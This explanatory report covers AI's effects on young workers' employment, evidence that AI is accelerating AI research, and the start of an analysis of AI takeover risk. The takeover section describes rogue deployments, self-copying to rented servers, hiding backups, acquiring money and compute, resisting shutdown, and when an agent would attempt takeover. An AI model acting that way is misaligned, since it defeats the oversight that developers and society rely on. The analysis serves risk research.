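The best-known evidence of harm to beginners comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The study followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

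Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the records show no widespread job losses across the economy.

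The employment gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it as an assistant. Base salaries changed little, though the records don't include bonuses or overtime.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts, not as proof that AI was the cause, and some of their own checks weaken the result. When they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9. This is hard to interpret, because something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may be hurting them because it is good at what people learn from textbooks.

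Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Within professional, information and financial services, however, it was more than 20 points in both. The fall in office industries therefore looks real, but the evidence doesn't support applying the 19% figure to young workers in general.

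Government records give some evidence that AI has reduced employment among young workers. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau paper, compares industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Hiring dropped immediately, which slightly weakens the case that AI was the cause. Few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months, but some may have hired less in anticipation.

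Young people who miss out on exposed jobs may end up in worse ones, which payroll records for a single occupation would not show. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) instead follows graduates by college major, rating each major's exposure by the jobs its graduates typically took before ChatGPT. It finds that for the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

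### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

All these studies compare jobs that AI could affect, but have no data on which employers use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has this data from a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff and teachers. It links their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

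The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in adopters' pay with the change in similar non-adopters' pay. Comparing only current pay would be misleading. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than workers without chatbots, but the gap was just as large before chatbots existed.

The estimated effects on pay and hours are close to zero, and the study rules out average effects larger than 2%. The same holds for people who use chatbots every day and for those who report saving over an hour a day. But about 17% of users whose employers had promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% of other users. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

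Early-career employment in several exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too, but workplaces that encourage chatbot use have not cut their share of young workers more than other workplaces have. Nationally, that share fell by 0.6 percentage points, and Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the fall.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the lack of entry-level jobs, but the comparison group would include firms that have not yet adopted AI but have stopped hiring juniors because they expect it to do their work soon. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that these firms' cuts would make adoption look harmless. The data also end before agents became widely useful, so the study provides little evidence about the systems that firms have bought since.

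### The occupational mix and the search for work

The Budget Lab at Yale University measures how much the occupational mix, the division of workers among occupations, has changed across the whole US labour market since November 2022. It uses this measure because large-scale automation should shrink the share of people in the occupations at greatest risk, as its researchers explain in an article for Brookings. They compare the change with those that followed the arrival of computers and of the internet, according to CFO Brew's *AI’s changes to the labor market may be slow in coming* (2025).

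In October 2025 the mix of US jobs was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the difference had begun before AI was in wide use, as Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports. The Yale Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear effect of AI on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

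Yale's result and the 19% gap in the payroll data can both be right, because Yale's test would detect an upheaval across the economy but could easily miss a change this small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of ADP's sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall of young workers in those two groups amounts to at most about 1% of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19). If experienced workers filled those jobs in the same occupations, the occupational mix wouldn't change at all.

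In November, the Cleveland Fed paper *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but weren't losing jobs any faster. Yale's researchers had found no such change in how long exposed workers stay unemployed, according to an early 2026 Fortune report carried by Briefly.

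Workers less exposed to AI are also taking longer to find jobs. In the Richmond Fed paper *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) attribute about half of the fall in job-finding since mid-2023 to people in less exposed occupations, and call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor. The Dallas Fed found in January that any effect of AI on total unemployment had been slight.

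This summer's graduates were a good test of AI's effect on jobs, since they entered the job market after firms had begun to use much more capable systems. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that the graduates' unemployment didn't jump compared with earlier summers, or with older graduates and young people without degrees, even when counting those who wanted a job but weren't searching. Unemployment figures don't show how many graduates settle for jobs that don't require a degree, but EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that the share of recent graduates in such jobs has risen only slightly in three years and is lower than in 2017.

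### Interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so people looking for their first job are affected first. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) says the job market for young people was already worsening before ChatGPT was widely available. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that the case for blaming AI for the weak entry-level job market is flawed. According to The Economist, they found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI had fallen as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones.

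Interest rates probably explain some of the gap but not most of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates narrowed the gap only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and suits manufacturing better than office work, which weakens this check. Tucker estimates that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment.

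Firms also hired too many people in exposed occupations during the pandemic, and some of the later decline was a correction. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points from its 2018–19 level to a peak in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had reversed the pandemic rise by late 2022. A correction should have ended there, but employment fell by another 17 points. This is a good argument against over-hiring as the main cause, though it doesn't establish that AI was responsible. Remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, remains a possible cause, and Fairlie and Wu found some link between it and graduates' unemployment this year.

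The choice of comparison group also affects the answer. EPI argues that AI is unlikely to be the main problem, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who mostly have jobs less exposed to AI. But comparing graduates with non-graduates measures only the difference between the two groups. The rise in unemployment among non-graduates shows that something besides AI is hurting young people, though AI could still be making things worse for graduates.

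AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some office occupations, but nobody can yet say by how much. The pattern by age and type of AI use is hard to explain without an effect from AI. But the Danish results and the early start of the decline make it unlikely that actual use of AI caused most of the fall before 2025. Since then, the gap in the payroll data has kept growing, but no study as good as the Danish one has examined employers that use agents.

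### Training, bargaining power and the share of income

The loss of on-the-job training is one concern about AI that would matter even if unemployment stayed at 4%. Junior lawyers learn to be senior lawyers partly by drafting routine contracts. A firm that gives this drafting to an AI agent saves money now and can hope to hire experienced lawyers whom other firms have trained. If most firms do the same, there will be too few experienced lawyers in ten years.

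Economists argue that AI can also make it easier to enter a profession, by giving beginners knowledge they would otherwise need years to acquire. There is some evidence of this in Denmark, where chatbot users have been more likely to change occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. People often change occupation because they have found a better-paid job, so chatbot use can't account for all of the difference.

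Employers also describe hiring more positively than the payroll data would suggest. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) cites a survey by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work in which 46% of employers that had at least explored AI said they increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13% said they reduced it. These are shares of employers rather than jobs, so cuts at a few large firms could outweigh increases at many small ones.

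Workers may also lose bargaining power. They can ask for more pay when they could easily find another job and their employer would struggle to replace them. In exposed occupations, finding another job now takes longer, and where AI lets a newcomer do an expert's work, the expert is easier to replace. The shrinking workforce could offset this. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who calls the November figures "awesomely strong" because few idle people are left to hire. Yet pay is rising more slowly than prices, which would be unexpected if workers had strong bargaining power.

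AI could also shift income from labour to capital, that is, from workers to the owners of firms and machines. Suppose a firm earns $100 and pays $60 of it in wages. If AI lets the same staff produce and sell 10% more at the same pay, the firm earns $110 and the workers' share falls from 60% to about 55%, even though nobody has lost their job or taken a pay cut.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, think AI has begun to slow wage growth. Writing for the investment firm Apollo, they compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in those highly exposed to AI, with no detectable effect on employment. They put the loss at $28 billion a year, less than 0.1% of US GDP. The evidence is thin because the effect was largest among the lowest-paid, whose unusually fast wage growth after the pandemic might have slowed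 anyway. The finding also fits poorly with the payroll data, where pay has hardly changed, and with the Danish results.

The usual reply is that earlier technologies eventually raised wages, as competition turned savings into lower prices and people moved into new kinds of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that employment and real wages grew strongly after the IT revolution, though some workers gained more than others. This argument depends on people keeping an advantage in the new tasks. So far they have, since the tasks that Danish workers took on are largely directing and checking AI. If AI became better at those too, wages could stop rising with output, and people might lose political influence along with their economic value.

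### What displacement on a transformative scale would look like

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Those rates would mean roughly 17 to 35 million people out of work in today's American labour force, compared with 6.9 million now. Fairlie and Wu report that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

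To confirm such a prediction, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would have to fall over several years while the economy's output kept growing. High unemployment alone would not be enough, because recessions also cause it, but output falls in a recession. The job losses would also have to reach experienced workers, be largest at the firms that use AI most, and persist because the people who lost their jobs could not find comparable work in other occupations.

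## AI research done by AI: whether progress feeds on itself

AI systems have had modest effects on output and jobs so far, but developers replace them every few months. If each generation helps researchers build a better one more quickly, the effects could grow from modest in 2026 to radical within a few years. People who agree about the economic data can therefore still disagree about whether a new industrial revolution is close.

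Research acceleration is the factor by which the use of AI speeds up progress in AI itself. At a constant factor of 2, developers make two years' progress every year, so future systems arrive sooner, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster, so the factor keeps rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its many authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

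### Faster coding, faster researchers and faster progress

Making coding ten times faster may barely speed up AI progress, because coding is only part of a researcher's work and researchers' work is only part of what makes models better. Suppose a researcher spends 40 of every 100 hours writing code, and agents cut those 40 hours to 4. The same work now takes 64 hours, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as productive.

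Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Researchers who are 1.56 times as productive, with the same number of chips, then improve the software only 1.25 times as fast. Models also get better because companies train them with more computing power. If this extra computing power normally accounts for half of all progress, and its contribution doesn't speed up, overall progress is about 12% faster.

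Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does a similar calculation in reverse, asking how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double the pace of overall progress. Software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments are equally important, researchers would then have to work up to nine times as fast. The easy ideas would also run out sooner, so the speed-up would have to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that researchers would by now need to work roughly ten times as fast. Having ten times as many researchers would not be enough, because people in a large team get in one another's way.

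Figures from inside the companies differ as this calculation would suggest. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a report from Anthropic that the lines of code its engineers add per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In an Anthropic survey this spring, staff estimated that their own productivity had risen about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Neither figure measures how fast the models are improving.

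### The condition for an intelligence explosion

If AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed fixed, doubling software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which would double research effort. But new ideas get harder to find, so whether progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

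To double efficiency once, the total effort so far has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Since research now proceeds at twice the earlier rate, each doubling compares with the one before it as follows:

time for this doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. The table assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent rate Chan and colleagues use.

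| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | About 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 45 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 20 years |

For r = 1.5, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 22 months. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody knows how much progress would happen before then.

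Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. From the averages, they calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed the same and nothing else slowed it. However, two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and one of them runs from 0.38 to 2.71, so the data don't rule out a feedback loop that dies out.

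The same calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That seems high, since researchers often duplicate one another's work, but this assumption matters far less than the value of r. If progress were only twice as fast and r stayed the same, the tenfold increase would take nearly two years, which is not much longer.

People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a different test for today's systems. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding staff and computing power. They roughly estimate that this would require research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even a fourfold gain in productivity between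 those two models would be only 9% per point. The feedback was therefore too weak to sustain itself, but they think it is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon be strong enough.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

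METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

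The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lewis described this problem with capability scales, where a claim that progress has doubled depends on which steps count as equal.

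The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier rate of progress was misleadingly slow, some of the apparent acceleration is a return to the normal rate.

In the published report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help rival developers go faster. METR says it found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Outsiders can partly check the 1.9 figure but have to trust METR about the 80% figure.

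Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 in the private version of that report and called a higher figure plausible. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, believes Anthropic has now passed the point its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". The estimate is uncertain, but it is hard to dismiss as marketing because outsiders with unusual access reached a slightly higher figure than the company had published.

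### OpenAI's researchers and a test of experimental judgement

In its September account, OpenAI describes a large increase in the use of agents but doesn't estimate how much faster its models are improving. Until June, agents in its research organisation worked fewer hours in total than people did. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was at a record high, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone. One team stopped holding office hours for technical problems because colleagues were taking them to agents.

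However, people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed, so an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. Agents mostly write code, monitor training runs and give technical help, and high-level planning is a minimal share of their output. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures of activity, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement.

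AI agents would save a lot of computing power if they could choose better experiments than people do, and *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests whether they can. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results for eight open-ended problems of the kind that leading AI companies work on. A fixed coding agent carries out the experiments, so a model gains no advantage from being better at programming. A model scores 2 if it matches a human expert's result using half as much computing power for experiments as the expert did.

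Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best human attempt on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above the experts' level. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. In the simple model above, cutting the computing power a company's agents need per result by more than half has much the same effect as more than doubling the company's chips.

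Performance on TasteVal doubles only every 14.6 months when measured by the quality of the final result, with no sign of a recent speed-up. This may be because results level off towards the end of a run, so even a slight improvement would otherwise take a lot more computing. The test also supplies the research problem, so it doesn't show whether a model would choose one worth solving.

### The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

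Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define a superhuman AI researcher, roughly, as one good enough that a company would rather use only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

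Lifland and colleagues start their forecast from METR's two main numbers. If progress is about twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That would put the real world five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. They then use several methods to estimate when a superhuman researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
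| Extend the recent trend in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in researchers' self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity gain per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software progress can sustain itself | Sometime in 2027 |
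| The group's full model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the dates fall in 2027, but they aren't six independent pieces of evidence, because several methods rely on data from Anthropic and the group says that METR's report influenced it more than any other source. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

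Even the most aggressive version of the full model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November, and filtering can't fix this problem. Keeping only the few simulations that match is reasonable if the model is right and its settings were wrong. But the model may be wrong, or METR's estimate may be too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the broad conclusion.

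### Few data points and unreliable self-reports

The evidence for an acceleration covers about a year of models from one company. Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, but a year is a short period from which to predict the next, particularly when the early part of the speed-up may have had other causes. A feedback loop also requires AI to keep increasing the pace of progress, which a faster trend alone doesn't establish. METR's estimate that AI now causes most of the acceleration is directly relevant, but it is a subjective judgement based mainly on evidence that outsiders can't see.

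Self-reports don't supply the missing evidence. In October, Anthropic's staff reported in informal emoji polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the tenfold speed-up that METR's result seems to require, but METR itself treats the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in answering such questions accurately. In METR's trial of experienced programmers the year before, participants thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

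### Whether computing power is the limit

Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but even the low end is far more than the few thousand people such a company employs. However, these AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, a thousand times as much labour makes software progress only about 32 times as fast.

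This changes the condition for an intelligence explosion. The formula holds only if research effort doubles whenever software efficiency does. If the computing power available for experiments stays fixed and matters as much as labour, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies research effort by only the square root of 2, and the ratio of one doubling time to the last becomes 2^(1/r − 1/2). With r at 1.5, each doubling would take 1.12 times as long as the one before, so progress would slow down. Acceleration would require r above 2. The published estimates of r come from years in which computing power also grew rapidly, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips.

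More efficient software could ease the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Each gain in efficiency would then allow more experiments, provided researchers can learn what they need from small models. If experiments instead have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, according to Chan and colleagues, who consider the question open. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that supports the pessimistic view: methods for the first stage of training have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. Small experiments may therefore miss some of the most valuable improvements.

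OpenAI's experience in August suggests that computing power is already scarce. New security restrictions limited where researchers could run the company's strongest model, and computing for one kind of training with that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, evidently because researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

Some work also takes time however many researchers there are. For example, major training runs can last three months or more, which limits how many completely new generations a company can train in a year. Developers can partly get around this limit by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody has good data on how much progress that would allow.

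### Choosing what to work on

AI can also speed up only some parts of its own development. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would cause a temporary burst of growth, not lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would only be twice as efficient as before.

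Agents are best at improvements that a computer can test quickly, such as making a program run faster. They are weaker at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

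*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched the human researchers in broad direction but did much worse on concrete approaches. Both benchmarks measure agreement with people, so a model with unusual but better ideas would score badly.

Other evidence is more favourable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing what to do in AI research 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Together with TasteVal, this suggests that models are already good at choosing the next experiment within a project. There is much weaker evidence that they can choose the project itself. People can keep choosing projects for now, but as agents speed up the rest of the work,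 a team's progress will depend increasingly on how quickly people can choose.

An acceleration might also stay within the fields where results are easy to check. The feedback loop requires only the skills that improve AI, and Cunningham and colleagues think these could improve quickly while skills in less tidy work improve slowly. METR's estimate is also for well-specified tasks. Such an acceleration could transform mathematics and software without much effect on most jobs, and so would not meet the strict definition. But it could spread to other work if, for instance, AI researchers discovered a way for models to learn a new job from a few examples.

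### What other forecasters expect

In August 2025, METR published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study that asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) how likely a threefold acceleration in effective compute was by 2029. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

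Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was more confident about a different event. In May 2026, he gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. This could happen without a threefold acceleration if limited computing power held back the pace.

The pilot study's figures are now out of date because the forecasters answered before the recent acceleration began. If METR's central estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is right, a threefold acceleration by 2029 is considerably more likely than they thought. But that estimate covers one company and uses a different measure, and a doubling over one year doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility, but there is too little public evidence to expect it. AI companies could narrow the disagreement considerably by publishing how they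 divide research spending between staff, experiments and agents, and how quickly their software is becoming more efficient.

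## Takeover capacity: what it means and how the argument for the risk runs

Faster AI research would lead sooner to systems that are more capable than the people supervising them, and some researchers fear that such systems could take over. In a takeover, AI systems gain control over society against human wishes, and people cannot regain it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument for this risk in six steps, and Carlsmith, a philosopher, assigns a probability to each. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, where the strict definition of transformative AI also originated.

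One AI system could take over alone, or many could do so collectively while competing with one another. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are powerless in the human world even though no single person or institution rules all of it.

### What counts as a takeover

In misuse, people are in charge. A terrorist who makes a weapon with the help of AI is carrying out a human plan, although AI may make the plan far more dangerous. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who showed that a system for designing medicines could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. That system had no aims of its own and would have been harmless if nobody had asked it for poisons.

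An accident can also do enormous damage without anyone losing control of society. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up. A power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to stop it, possibly with more skill than they had.

A rogue deployment consists of agents running on their own without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. An agent that copies itself to a rented server and runs there for a weekend until someone notices would be a small, short-lived example. A rogue deployment could be a step towards a takeover if it grew. A takeover could also begin without one, if systems that people had put in charge of power stations or weapons refused to give up control.

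People might instead lose influence gradually, by handing one decision after another to AI because it was cheaper or better at making them. That loss could be as permanent as one caused by an AI system seizing power.

A takeover could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. Carlsmith's report follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction, and they misread Carlsmith's report as using it that way too.

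### Capacity, propensity and opportunity

A system's takeover capacity is its ability to succeed at a takeover if it tried. Its propensity is how likely it is to try, and its opportunity is how far circumstances would allow a takeover. For example, a locksmith has the capacity to burgle most houses but usually doesn't want to. An incompetent thief can still get in if someone leaves the door open.

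Evidence about one of the three is easy to mistake for evidence about another. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software at the bank's request has shown a skill that would be useful in a takeover, but this isn't evidence that it would break into a bank unasked.

The opposite mistake is to treat a worrying tendency as a sign of dangerous ability. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of simple AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The players received no reward for touching blocks and ramps, but they learned to seize them and lock them in place because controlling them helped them win. This is some evidence that training can produce a tendency to acquire resources, but these players could not affect anything outside the game.

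A clean record may also reflect a lack of opportunity. If an agent has only worked on an isolated computer with someone reading every command, its good behaviour shows little about what it would do with a company's passwords and no supervision.

Capacity and propensity are also connected, because a system that plans well won't attempt something it expects to fail. Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at −50 and its best permitted course of action at 20. It will try only if

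100p − 50(1 − p) > 20

where p is its chance of success. That requires p to be above 47%. With a 40% chance, the agent behaves perfectly, and a more capable version with a 60% chance and exactly the same values does not. Good behaviour by weak systems is therefore limited evidence about strong ones.

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith breaks the decision down in a similar way, using the example of an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. She might hold back because she would probably be caught, because she thinks theft is wrong, or because she is content with her job. Companies can likewise change an AI system's motives or its options. Societies do both to prevent crime, making it hard to get away with and teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith thinks debate about AI has focused too much on the extremes, where a system either can be trusted with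 unlimited power or is so well confined that its motives don't matter.

### The parts of takeover capacity

A takeover would probably require a system to pursue an aim for months or years. The system would have to carry out its plan consistently, recover from mistakes and keep its activities from undermining one another. Time horizons measure a related ability, but METR's 27-hour tasks come with clear instructions, and nobody is trying to make the agent fail.

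The system would also need money and computing power. It could get money by selling services, investing, stealing, or winning over wealthy people. Computing power would let it run more copies of itself, or run them faster. But chips are scarce and a chip factory costs billions of dollars, so it might be easier to take over existing computers than to make new ones.

To continue running without permission, a system would need machines that its developer couldn't switch off. It would have to hide, keep backup copies, or make its removal too damaging. Carlsmith points out that some activities are hard to hide because they require large facilities, such as research laboratories and factories.

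Many copies of one model can divide up work and share information faster than a human organisation. OpenAI has already used a group of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. But copies tend to have the same blind spots, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. Systems with different aims might cooperate against people or get in one another's way.

Finally, the system would have to prevail over people and the AI systems that defend them. Whether it could depends as much on the defenders as on the attacker. A system that was brilliant at hacking might still fail if AI had already found and repaired most software flaws. A system that outperforms the best individuals might not outperform the best organisations, especially if they have AI of their own. Physical control would be easier to gain if more factories, vehicles and weapons ran without human workers, because the system would have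 fewer people to pay, persuade or threaten.

These abilities can partly substitute for one another. A very persuasive system, for example, might get people to give it money and machines. But a severe weakness in one ability could still make a takeover fail. A system that had made a fortune would lose it if it couldn't prevent its developer from deleting every copy of the system.

### Carlsmith's six premises

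Carlsmith's argument is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people.

Each probability below is for the years up to 2070 and assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

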